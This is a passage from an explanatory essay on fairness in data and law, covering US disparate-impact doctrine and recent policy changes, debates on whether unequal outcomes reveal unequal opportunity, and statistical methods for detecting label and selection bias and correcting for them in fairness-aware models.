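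The court didn't find that men and women were equally interested. A university with fewer female athletes could still comply if it met the interests of the women who wanted to play and were able to. Brown couldn't show that it had done so, because it had just demoted two women's teams that had players. The court objected to treating recorded interest as a fixed fact that could justify offering women fewer opportunities.

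If lower interest can always be attributed to lower opportunity, no survey could show that women would remain less interested under equal conditions. A better test would be to change the opportunities, for example by adding a women's team and a men's team at a college and seeing whether each fills. The growth of girls' high school sport is evidence of this kind, although many other things changed over the same fifty years.

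### The presumption in American employment law

A court can presume that rates are equal without believing it, because the presumption only decides who should explain a gap. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. Of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers in 1971, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. In Atlanta, where Black people made up 22% of the metropolitan population, all 57 of the company's long-distance drivers were white.

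The Supreme Court explained in a footnote that such figures are evidence of intentional discrimination because, without some other explanation, it expected fair hiring to "in time result in a work force more or less representative" of the local population. The Court acknowledged in the same footnote that the law doesn't require a workforce to mirror the population. The government also had testimony about more than 40 specific incidents. Later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Court added that comparisons with the general population may mean little when a job requires special qualifications. The presumption is therefore most reasonable for jobs that many people could do and want to do.

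Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was more sceptical in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). White supervisors had repeatedly passed over Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, for promotion. The Court agreed that employees could use statistics to challenge promotions based on supervisors' subjective judgement. But in a part of the opinion joined by only three other justices, O'Connor called it "completely unrealistic" to assume that discrimination is the only reason people aren't spread across jobs as they would be by chance. She worried that employers who couldn't explain every imbalance would adopt quotas to avoid lawsuits.

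In *Teamsters*, the Supreme Court used statistics as evidence of intent to discriminate. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), American employment law has also recognized disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

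Regulators use a ratio of 0.8 between selection rates as a rough threshold for investigating such practices. This four-fifths rule, called the 80 percent rule earlier, comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under those guidelines, smaller differences can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant.

The rule makes sense as a screening device only if the share of suitable applicants is similar in each group. If 60% of one group's applicants and 45% of the other's could do the job, an employer who selected exactly those applicants would have a ratio of 0.75 and fail. An employer can also fail by chance. If one tossed a fair coin for each of 20 applicants from each group, the ratio would be below 0.8 nearly half the time. These are reasons to treat a failed test as grounds for investigation rather than as proof of discrimination.

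### American policy since Executive Order 14281

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, rejects disparate-impact liability on the grounds that it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. The Justice Department quoted this passage when it announced a legal opinion on the subject in June 2026. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the order tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and calls for the repeal or amendment of those under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes.

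The Justice Department removed its Title VI rules in December 2025. By July 2026 the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor had followed, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. The Education Department also rescinded its rule that month, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases.

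The June opinion, from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), concerns Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. It concludes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Before an employer had to justify a practice, workers would have to show that the practice itself caused the gap, and not external factors or the employer's other practices. They would also have to identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Employers would only have to show that the practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose.

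The opinion states the executive branch's position and doesn't change Title VII. Ogletree Deakins notes that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims, and that employers must still show business necessity once a worker identifies a practice that causes a disparity. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* reports that many states have been adding disparate-impact liability to their own laws. The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the hiring guidelines for review.

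The order's phrase "near insurmountable presumption" overstates what the statute requires. An employer can lawfully keep a practice that produces a gap if it shows business necessity and the worker can't identify a less discriminatory alternative. The order's point about incentives, which O'Connor had also made, is stronger. Proving that a hiring test predicts performance can be expensive, so some employers may prefer to equalize their selection rates instead.

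The federal government still treats unequal rates as evidence. The departments that repealed their Title VI rules stated that data on disparities can still help to prove intentional discrimination, which is how the Supreme Court used them in *Teamsters*. But the commission plans to collect less of this data. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that it voted 2–1 in July to propose ending a requirement, dating from 1966, that employers with at least 100 workers report how many people of each sex, race and ethnicity they employ in ten broad job categories. Without these reports, it would be harder to establish even whether the recorded rates are equal.

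The Supreme Court is now considering a case in which the people alleging discrimination object to parity as the standard of comparison. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that a group of parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, claims that a school district designed its admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American students. Their share of places at selective schools fell after the district began to consider poverty at applicants' previous schools. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans were not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool.

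That comparison can miss a disadvantage if the groups' applicants differ in their results. Suppose 40% of Asian American applicants and 20% of others would have won places under the old rules, and a new policy lowers the Asian American rate to 25%. Asian Americans would still be overrepresented relative to their share of applicants, even though many of them would have lost places because of the policy. Whether the old rules were a fair baseline is a separate question. The Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates.

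### Do unequal outcomes show unequal opportunities?

In *Defending Equality of Outcome* (2004), the political theorist Anne Phillips argues that unequal outcomes between groups are evidence of unequal opportunities. Two individuals with the same opportunities can end up in different positions because they made different choices. Choice is a weaker explanation for a systematic difference between women and men, because we then have to explain why women as a group choose differently. Phillips thinks unequal opportunity is the better explanation unless women and men naturally differ in the relevant abilities or ambitions.

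Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that groups with different cultures can choose differently from the same set of options. A religious community that values early marriage, or distrusts higher education, will probably produce fewer doctors even if no medical school discriminates against its members. Phillips's inference is more convincing for groups that aren't defined by shared values, such as women. Even for these groups, a critic can ask whether a choice is less free because upbringing influenced it, since upbringing influences everyone's choices.

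The economist Thomas Sowell rejects the expectation of equal outcomes. In *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018), he points out that success in many fields depends on having several prerequisites at once. A person who lacks only one may fail completely, so modest differences between groups can produce large differences in outcomes. For example, if a career requires five independent qualities, and each is present in 80% of one group and 70% of another, 33% of the first group and 17% of the second will have all five.

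Sowell also uses evidence from families. National Merit finalists are American high school students with outstanding test scores, and more than half of the finalists from five-child families were the firstborn. If children of the same parents have such unequal outcomes, he argues, we shouldn't expect equality between groups whose histories, locations and average ages differ.

The arithmetic of prerequisites is sound, but it applies equally to unfair treatment. If one group faces slight discrimination at each of five stages of a career, the effects multiply in the same way. The model shows how small causes can produce a large gap, but it does not identify those causes. It does give a reason not to assume that a large gap must have a large cause, such as a single prejudiced employer.

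The evidence about siblings may even support Phillips. One common explanation for firstborns' success is that they have their parents' undivided attention for a time, an advantage that younger siblings lack through no fault of their own. If this explanation is right, the example shows that one can't infer discrimination by the testing organization from unequal outcomes, but one could still infer unequal opportunity in a broad sense. Phillips and Sowell disagree partly because they differ on what a gap is supposed to prove.

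The remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns how often large gaps would occur under equal opportunity. Suppose we initially think that equal and unequal opportunity are equally likely, and that a gap of the observed size would appear in 90% of cases of unequal opportunity. If it would appear in only 10% of cases of equal opportunity, observing it raises the probability of unequal opportunity from 50% to 90%. If it would appear in 60% of cases of equal opportunity, the probability rises only to 60%. Sowell's examples give us reason to think that large gaps would be common under equal opportunity for many labels, but they don't establish this for any particular label.

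## Can recorded data show whether the original labels satisfied parity?

Even if two groups have the same underlying rate, their rates in a sample will usually differ a little. Suppose a bank's records show that 60% of Group 1 and 55% of Group 2 repaid. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies from one sample to the next, is

√(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂),

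where r₁ and r₂ are the recorded rates and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap that large would occur about one time in forty. With 200 people in each group, the gap is about one standard error, and chance would produce one at least as large nearly a third of the time. A small group limits the precision however large the other one is. With 10,000 people in Group 1 and 200 in Group 2, the gap is still only 1.4 standard errors.

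Larger samples reduce this kind of error, but they don't remove bias in how labels are recorded. If 60% of both groups repaid and the bank wrongly recorded one in twelve of Group 2's repayments as defaults, its recorded repayment rates would be 60% and 55% however many customers it had. With a million records for each group, the bank could establish that the recorded rates differ, but not that the original rates did.

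### Two ways to distort a fair world

Favier and colleagues examine what bias would do to labels that originally satisfied parity. Their model distorts the original data with either label bias, which only changes some people's labels, or selection bias, which only removes some people from the dataset. The chance that a person is relabeled or removed depends only on their group and original label. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification may not describe real bias perfectly.

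For label bias, let t be the share of a group's original positives who have a positive record, and f the share of its original negatives who have one. Among group members with features x, let p(x) be the original share of positives and r(x) the recorded share. Positive records belong either to positives who kept their label or to negatives who gained one, so

r(x) = t × p(x) + f × (1 − p(x)) = f + (t − f) × p(x).

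The recorded rate is therefore a linear function of the original rate, with the same t and f for all features (Theorem 5.1). Label bias doesn't change who is in the dataset, so averaging over the group gives the same relation between the group's original and recorded base rates.

For selection bias, let k₁ be the share of a group's positives who enter the dataset and k₀ the share of its negatives who do. Out of N members with features x, N × p(x) × k₁ positives and N × (1 − p(x)) × k₀ negatives enter. Dividing the first number by the second gives the recorded odds:

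r(x)/(1 − r(x)) = (k₁/k₀) × p(x)/(1 − p(x)).

Selection bias therefore multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every combination of feature values and for the group as a whole (Theorem 5.2). The table compares label bias (t = 0.8, f = 0.1) to selection bias that makes positives half as likely as negatives to enter the data.

| Original share of positives | Recorded share under label bias | Recorded share under selection bias |
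|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 24% | 11% |
| 50% | 45% | 33% |
| 80% | 66% | 67% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% |

Label bias and selection bias have similar effects in the middle of the table but differ at the ends. When everyone in a subgroup is positive, label bias removes some of their positive labels, so a member's label is no longer certain. Selection bias removes some of the people instead, and the label stays certain because everyone left is positive.

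### When parity and label bias cannot explain the data

Label bias narrows the range of possible recorded rates, so the highest and lowest recorded rates limit how much bias there could have been. Let H be the highest recorded rate for any set of features in a group, L the lowest, and R the group's recorded base rate. Suppose t ≥ f, meaning that original positives are at least as likely as original negatives to have a positive record. Every recorded rate then lies between f and t, so t is at least H and f is at most L.

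If p is the group's original base rate, then R = f(1 − p) + tp. Since f can't be below 0 and t is at least H, R is at least Hp. Since f is at most L and t can't exceed 1, R is at most L(1 − p) + p. Solving both inequalities for p gives

(R − L)/(1 − L) ≤ p ≤ R/H.

Each group has its own such interval. Under parity, the groups share one original base rate, which must lie in both intervals. If the intervals don't overlap, label bias can't have produced the data from labels that satisfied parity (Theorem 6.1).

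Favier and colleagues illustrate the test with two toy datasets that record people's sex, degree and label. The second, with 90 men and 90 women, is the one from the earlier discussion of group identity. In the first dataset, no man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label, but 24 of the 32 men with master's degrees and all 21 with doctorates do. The women with positive labels are none of the 20 with bachelor's degrees, 4 of the 8 with master's degrees and 6 of the 9 with doctorates.

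| Dataset | Group | Lowest rate (L) | Highest rate (H) | Recorded base rate (R) | Possible original base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Men | 0 | 1 | 45/63 = 5/7 | Exactly 5/7 (71%) |
| First | Women | 0 | 2/3 | 10/37 | 10/37 to 15/37 (27% to 41%) |
| Second | Men | 1/3 | 2/3 | 50/90 = 5/9 | 1/3 to 5/6 (33% to 83%) |
| Second | Women | 1/3 | 2/3 | 40/90 = 4/9 | 1/6 to 2/3 (17% to 67%) |

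The first dataset fails the test. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label, so no man's label can have been changed from positive to negative. No man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label, so none can have been changed the other way. The men's recorded labels must therefore be correct, and their original base rate was 5/7. The women's original base rate could have been at most 15/37.

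The assumption that t ≥ f affects the result here, although the proof presents it as a harmless simplification. If every man's recorded label were the reverse of his original one, the men's original base rate would have been 2/7, or 29%, which falls inside the women's interval. Hardly anyone would believe that explanation, but the theorem rules it out only by assumption.

In the second dataset, the intervals overlap from 1/3 to 2/3. Favier and colleagues prove that label bias could have produced the data from any original base rate in the overlap (Theorem 6.2). Here are three of the possible histories.

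| Original base rate for both sexes | Change to the men's labels | Change to the women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | None | 10 of 50 positives became negative |
| 50% | 5 of 45 negatives became positive | 5 of 45 positives became negative |
| 44% | 10 of 50 negatives became positive | None |

The same data could have arisen without bias if 56% of the men and 44% of the women really had the positive label. Passing the test therefore means only that label bias could account for the gap, and is not evidence that the original labels satisfied parity.

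The first dataset is compatible with label bias if the fair world satisfied parity given the features instead of label parity. At every level of education, the women's recorded rate is two thirds of the men's. We would expect this if men and women with the same degree originally had the same chance of a positive label and a third of the women's positive labels then became negative. In that case, 15 of the 37 women would originally have had positive labels, a lower rate than the men's because fewer of the women had advanced degrees. The second dataset doesn't fit this explanation, because men and women have the same rate among people with bachelor's degrees and doctorates but not among those with master's degrees, and no linear relation can produce that pattern (Theorem 6.6).

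### Why confident predictions decide the test

Without any features, the highest and lowest rates both equal the group's base rate, and the interval runs from 0% to 100%. Features narrow the interval only if they identify some people who almost certainly have the positive label and others who almost certainly don't.

In the COMPAS data from earlier, the result is sensitive to the lowest and highest rearrest rates that the features can identify. The recorded rates of rearrest were 51.4% for black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. Suppose the features can identify people in each group with rates as low as 15% and as high as 85%. The original base rate must then be between 43% and 60% for black defendants and between 29% and 46% for white defendants. These intervals overlap, so parity remains possible. If the extremes were 10% and 90%, the intervals would be 46% to 57% and 33% to 44%.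 These do not overlap, so the test would reject parity combined with label bias.

An analyst has to estimate these extreme rates, which is harder than estimating a base rate. In the first toy dataset, all 21 men with doctorates have positive labels, but that would happen about one time in nine even if the true rate were 90%. The conclusion would still hold if the true rates were 90% for men with doctorates and 10% for men with bachelor's degrees, because the men's interval would be about 66% to 77%, well above the women's.

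Detailed features make the problem worse. If no two people have the same features, every recorded rate is 0% or 100%, and each interval shrinks to the group's recorded base rate, so any gap between the groups' base rates would appear to refute parity. A predictive model can avoid this by pooling similar people, but if the model is overconfident, the intervals will be too narrow. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems require perfect knowledge of the recorded probabilities and that exact certainty is an unrealistically strict condition.

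They also suggest that poor predictions for one group can be a sign of label bias, but poor predictions can have other causes. For example, the earlier predictor of sports enthusiasm was worse for women because data on volleyball was missing.

The test also assumes that the bias is unrelated to the features. In the first dataset, if both base rates had originally been 5/7, about 26 of the 37 women would have been positive, and 16 of them would have lost their positive labels. This could have happened if the assessors had been especially harsh on women with bachelor's degrees. The test therefore rules out only label bias that affects all positive women equally.

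### Selection bias can explain any gap

No similar test exists for selection bias. Under parity, both groups start with the same odds of a positive label, and selection multiplies each group's odds by its own factor. The ratio of the groups' recorded odds must therefore equal the ratio of these factors:

[R₁/(1 − R₁)] ÷ [R₂/(1 − R₂)] = (k₁/k₀ in Group 1) ÷ (k₁/k₀ in Group 2).

For any value of the left side, some selection rates will match it. Favier and colleagues conclude that every dataset is compatible with original parity followed by selection bias (Theorem 6.3). Certainty doesn't help show whether the original labels satisfied parity, because selection bias preserves it.

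Even the first toy dataset could have come from labels that satisfied parity. It has 45 positive and 18 negative men, or 2.5 positives for every negative. If the dataset includes all the men and all 27 negative women, parity requires that there were originally 67 or 68 positive women, of whom only 10 entered the dataset.

Knowing how the data were collected can make such a history implausible. In the Adult dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned more than $50,000, an odds ratio of about 3.5. If selection among women alone explained this gap, the survey must have been about 3.5 times as likely to include a low-earning woman as a high-earning one. The data can't rule that out, but it would be an extraordinary failure for a national survey designed to be representative.

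Outside information about features can also help, even if it includes no labels. In the first toy dataset, a bachelor's degree is the highest qualification of 20 of the 27 negative women and none of the positive ones. Selection that depends only on group and label leaves these proportions unchanged. If 5/7 of women were originally positive, 2/7 × 20/27, or 21%, of women in the population would have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. If the women's recorded base rate of 10/37 were correct, the figure would be 54%. A census of women's qualifications could therefore distinguish between the two explanations.

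### Labels that exist only for the people selected

A bank observes repayment only for its borrowers, so lending data have what researchers call selective labels. These labels don't fit the model above exactly, because the bank selects borrowers by features such as income.

Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2, and 90% of the approved applicants in each group repay. The base rates of repayment are equal among borrowers but may differ among applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that parity among the people accepted doesn't guarantee parity in the whole population. They warn that a lender could reduce the gap among borrowers by choosing similar borrowers from each group, which would hide the gap among applicants.

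Without further assumptions, the bank can only calculate a range for each group's base rate. In Group 1, 72% of all applicants borrowed and repaid, and another 20% were never approved. If none of those 20% would have repaid, the base rate is 72%, and if all of them would have, it is 92%. The range for Group 2 is 45% to 95%. Parity is possible, but so is a gap of 47 points in Group 1's favour or 23 points in Group 2's. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow these ranges.

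The bank could fill in the missing labels with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in the predictions then affect the gap. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of each group that the bank rejects, and e₁ and e₂ are the amounts by which it overestimates repayment among the rejected, then

estimated gap = true gap + (q₁e₁ − q₂e₂),

where each gap is Group 1's rate minus Group 2's. Suppose the bank predicts that 90% of rejected applicants would have repaid, as the borrowers did, but the true figures are 70% in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2. The true base rates are then 86% and 70%, while the estimated ones are both 90%. The errors add 4 points to Group 1's rate and 20 points to Group 2's, which exactly hides the 16-point gap.

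A better estimate is possible if the bank's decisions depended only on recorded features. Rejected applicants would then have the same chance of repaying as approved applicants with the same features, provided the bank approved some. The assumption fails if loan officers also relied on impressions from interviews that they didn't record. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable. They similarly can determine only a range if they place no restrictions on selection, but get an exact answer if they make an assumption of this kind.

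### Using lenient judges to estimate base rates

Bail decisions create the same problem, because only released defendants can miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found a way to estimate the missing rates. They studied 595,186 cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released 73% of defendants. Among those released, the rate of pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) was 6.6 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants.

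The method relies on the city's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within each court and period. If a judge had released everyone, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for all defendants. No judge did, but some released far more defendants than others, and the defendants whom lenient judges released generally had higher misconduct rates. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, separately for black and white defendants, and extended each curve to a release rate of 100%.

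| Curve | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 7.5 |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 |

If the errors for the two groups are independent, each gap is at least two and a half standard errors from zero, which is fairly strong evidence that the base rates of recorded misconduct differ. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on the curve. To check the method, Arnold and colleagues applied it to predictions of misconduct based on recorded characteristics. They could calculate these predictions for every defendant, and the extended curves came close to the true averages.

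Data from lenient judges provide useful limits even without extending a curve. If a judge releases 90% of defendants and 35% of those released commit misconduct, the misconduct rate for all the judge's defendants must be between 31.5% and 41.5%.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, apply a similar idea to other decisions. If one loan officer rejects an applicant, another might have approved someone just like them, so differences between officers help fill in the missing labels. However, Chen, Li and Mao consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong.

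The lenient-judge method corrects for selection but not for label bias, such as the unequal arrest rates for the same crime that Yeom and Tschantz mention. Arnold and colleagues say that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods could contribute to the difference. The estimates are therefore evidence against parity in recorded misconduct, but not necessarily against parity in actual behaviour.

### Detecting bias in practice

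Recent methods for finding biased data often look for indirect signs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Data Bias Profile" that an analyst can calculate without unbiased data. It measures under-representation as the difference between the groups' shares of the dataset, which the analyst has to compare with their shares of the relevant population.

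Checking whether a dataset includes the right number of women doesn't show whether their base rate is right. If the dataset omits 90% of women regardless of their labels, women are under-represented, but their base rate is correct apart from sampling error. If it omits half of the positive women and replaces them with extra negative ones, the number of women is correct, but their base rate is too low.

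The profile's measure of label bias uses a classifier trained on the recorded labels. It compares how often the classifier ranks a positive person above a negative one within each group and across groups. Wrong labels should make the disadvantaged group's positives and negatives harder to tell apart. When Ceccon and colleagues changed positive labels to negative in that group, the measure rose in nearly all of their datasets, although the increase was barely noticeable for COMPAS.

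A high value doesn't prove that labels are wrong, because one group can be harder to predict. In the earlier example of two rooms, half the people in each room get heads and every result is recorded correctly. If we pick one person with heads and one with tails from Room A, the number on the coin ranks them correctly 80% of the time, counting ties as half. In Room B the figure is 60%. For pairs from different rooms, it is 90% if the person with heads is from Room A and 70% if they are from Room B. The measure of label bias is the average of the difference within rooms (80% − 60%) and the difference across rooms (90% − 70%), so it would be 0.2 even though every label is correct. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that differ, and they don't say how high a value should cause concern.

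Other methods look for individual labelling mistakes. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, score each training example by its estimated contribution to a model's errors on test examples. In one experiment, they relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s in a set of handwritten 4s and 9s. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. In a second experiment, they changed 20% of the positive labels for a lung condition in chest X-rays to negative. The false labels again tended to have higher scores, but the evidence was weaker.

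Handwritten digits are an easy case, because a model can usually tell a 4 from a 9 with near certainty, so a wrong label stands out. The experiment also treated the 9s as the disadvantaged group, so group and original label were the same. It therefore didn't test whether the method can separate biased labels from a real difference in base rates. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) addresses a harder task, in which labels mark the outline of an object in an image. It looks for errors that consistently go in one direction within a group, without assuming that the analyst knows the true outlines.

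Stronger assumptions make it possible to test parity itself. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, consider conditions that doctors often miss, such as injuries from intimate partner violence. They cite an estimate that only about 25% of true cases of these injuries are diagnosed. They assume that doctors never diagnose the condition in someone who doesn't have it, that the chance of missing a case depends only on the patient's group, and that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whatever their group. The recorded rate among patients in a group with symptoms x is then t × p(x), where t is the fraction of the group's true cases that are diagnosed and p(x) is the same for every group. Dividing one group's recorded rate by another's for the same symptoms therefore gives the ratio of their values of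 t. Dividing the ratio of their overall recorded rates by this number gives the ratio of their true base rates. If that ratio is 1, the labels satisfy parity, even if neither base rate is known.

In the first toy dataset, women's recorded rates are two thirds of men's at each level of education, so t is two thirds as high for women. Correcting for this raises the women's base rate from 27% to 41% relative to the men's 71%. The original positive label was therefore about 1.8 times as common among men as among women, compared with 2.6 times in the records. The second dataset violates the assumptions, since the ratio of women's rates to men's is 1 at two levels of education and one half at the third.

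Shanmugam and Pierson recommend checking for such violations by testing whether a model without these restrictions fits the data better. If the restricted model fits badly, something is wrong with the assumptions, but they can also be wrong when it fits well. If the same symptoms indicate a higher risk in the group where the condition is more common, the method underestimates the difference between the groups.

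The most direct approach is to check some of the labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) builds assumptions about bias into a classifier's training. It takes the error rates from expert knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and correct labels, because learning the error rates and the original labels together has no unique solution.

Suppose the recorded repayment rates are 60% in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2, and an auditor rechecks 400 randomly chosen defaults in Group 2. If 50 of those customers had repaid, then about 12.5% of the group's recorded defaults are wrong. Group 2's original repayment rate would be 40% + 0.125 × 60% = 47.5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If all the other labels are correct, label bias explains 7.5 points of the 20-point gap. An auditor can check loan repayments against bank statements but has no similar way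 to check for unreported crimes.

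## Does enforcing parity restore labels that originally satisfied it?

When nobody can recheck the labels, one option is to assume that the original labels satisfied parity and train a model whose predictions satisfy it too, in the hope that this constraint will undo the bias. Success depends largely on whether the bias changed people's labels or removed people from the data.

### The correct model on biased data

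A model is correct here if its score for each person is the probability that their original label was positive, given their group and features. Its average score in each group equals that group's original base rate, so if the original labels satisfied parity, the correct model's average score is the same in both groups.

Label bias, as Favier and colleagues define it, changes some labels but leaves the people in the dataset and their features unchanged. The correct model's scores don't depend on the recorded labels, so its average scores stay equal across groups on the biased data. A parity constraint therefore allows the correct model but excludes one that reproduces the gap in the records.

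Selection bias changes the mix of people in the data. Suppose Group 2 has 1,000 members, half with a 20% chance of the positive label and half with an 80% chance, and the data leave out half of the members with positive labels.

| Original chance | Members originally | Positives left | Negatives left | Members left | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 50 | 400 | 450 | 11% |
| 80% | 500 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 67% |
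| Whole group | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 33% |

The recorded base rate falls from 50% to 33%. The correct model still gives scores of 20% and 80%, but only 300 of the remaining 750 people get the higher score, so the average score is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%. If Group 1 has the same original chances and no missing members, its average score is 50%. The correct model therefore has a parity gap of 6 percentage points on the biased data but none in the full population.

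A model that satisfies parity on these data has to overshoot. It could, for example, add 6 points to every score in Group 2, raising them to 26% and 86%. The group's average would be 50% among the remaining 750 people but 56% among the original 1,000, so the model would favour Group 2 by 6 points.

The size of the shift follows from the selection rates. If a share k₁ of a group's positives and a share k₀ of its negatives enter the data, the correct model's average on the biased data is

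p + (k₁ − k₀) × V/K,

where p is the original base rate, V is the variance of the original chances within the group, and K is the share of the group that remains. In the example, V is 0.09 and K is 0.75, so the shift is −0.5 × 0.09/0.75 = −0.06.

Favier and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.4 that the correct model's average rises if positives are more likely than negatives to enter the data, and falls if they are less likely. The average can't change for a group whose features carry no information about the label, because everyone in it has the same chance of a positive label and V is therefore zero.

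Theorem 6.5 applies this to two groups. If selection works against positives in only one group, the correct model has a parity gap on the biased data regardless of the dataset's size, with the same exception for uninformative features.

Treating both groups alike doesn't guarantee a gap of zero either. Suppose both groups lose half of their positives, but the original chances in Group 1 are 40% and 60% instead of 20% and 80%. The recorded base rate is 33% in both groups, so the records satisfy parity, but the correct model averages 49% in Group 1 and 44% in Group 2.

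These results concern average scores. Groups with equal average scores can still have unequal selection rates, and forcing those rates to be equal can reduce accuracy even when there is no bias to correct.

### An experiment with known original labels

Real datasets rarely include the original labels, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, generated data for which they knew them. In their synthetic data, the features and the original labels were independent of group, so the groups were identical before they added bias. They repeated each experiment on ten randomly generated datasets and compared six models:

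- an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels;
- the same classifier trained on the original labels, as an ideal;
- a baseline that assigned labels at random, at the rates in the biased data;
- a classifier with a penalty for the squared difference between the groups' average scores in the training data;
- a classifier trained on data to which they had applied reweighing, a method from Kamiran and Calders that gives some people more weight than others;
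- a "semi-supervised" classifier with the same penalty, but calculated on separate, unlabelled data without selection bias.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found. They averaged it over the two labels, weighting each label by how common it was. They measured parity as the ratio of the groups' selection rates.

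The first experiment varied the amount of label bias. The models closest to parity predicted the original labels more accurately than the ordinary classifier did, and their advantage grew as label bias increased. They sometimes looked less accurate than the ordinary classifier when evaluated against the biased labels.

As the bias increased, the ordinary classifier's score against the biased labels first fell and then rose. Favier and colleagues explain that moderate bias makes the labels harder to predict, but extreme bias makes them easier. If nearly every positive in a group is labeled negative, group membership alone is enough to predict the labels well.

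Wick and colleagues ran a similar test on the COMPAS data, treating the recorded two-year recidivism labels as the original ones and adding label bias to them. When they first removed some people to equalize the base rates, enforcing parity again improved accuracy. When they left the base rates unequal, enforcing parity reduced accuracy at low levels of label bias and improved it only at high levels. A parity constraint can therefore help even if the original labels violated parity, provided the bias it corrects is larger than the error it introduces.

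The second experiment kept label bias at 20% and made positives increasingly rare in the disadvantaged group's training data. The ordinary classifier selected too few people from that group. The penalized classifier and the one trained with reweighing overcompensated and selected too few from the other group. All three became less accurate as selection bias increased. Theorems 6.4 and 6.5 predict this overcompensation for a model that equalizes averages on the biased data.

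The semi-supervised classifier stayed close to parity at every level of selection bias. The only extra data it needed were the features of a representative set of people, without labels. A bank might have these because it keeps applications from people it turned down, but a police force has no comparable record of everyone it could have stopped.

Wick and colleagues built equal base rates into their synthetic data, so we can't learn from the experiment how often real labels satisfied parity before bias. They acknowledge that their conclusions don't apply where their assumptions fail. Equal base rates didn't guarantee the result, though, since even random selection satisfies parity.

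### Reweighing as the reverse of selection

Reweighing makes the label independent of group in the training data before a model is trained on it. Each combination of group and label gets a weight equal to the share of the data it would make up if group and label were independent, divided by the share it actually makes up. Favier and colleagues show that this multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, whatever their features. Selection bias also multiplies the odds by a single factor within each group, so reweighing has the right form to reverse it.

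In the earlier example, Group 1 has 500 positives and 500 negatives, while Group 2 has 250 positives and 500 negatives left. Reweighing gives Group 2's positives a weight of 1.29 and its negatives 0.86, which multiplies the group's odds of a positive label by 1.5. It multiplies Group 1's odds by 0.75. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly gives scores of 16% and 75% in both groups, compared with original chances of 20% and 80%.

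People with the same features now have the same score regardless of group, but the scores are slightly too low. Selection reduced the overall share of positives from 50% to 43%, and reweighing keeps it at 43%. Favier and colleagues note that reweighing reverses selection exactly only if selection left the overall share of positives unchanged. Counting each of Group 2's positives twice would restore 20% and 80%, but an analyst could justify that only if they knew Group 1's data were complete.

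Reweighing is less suited to label bias. Label bias doesn't multiply the odds by a constant, so a single factor for each group generally can't reverse it.

### Favier and colleagues' own experiments

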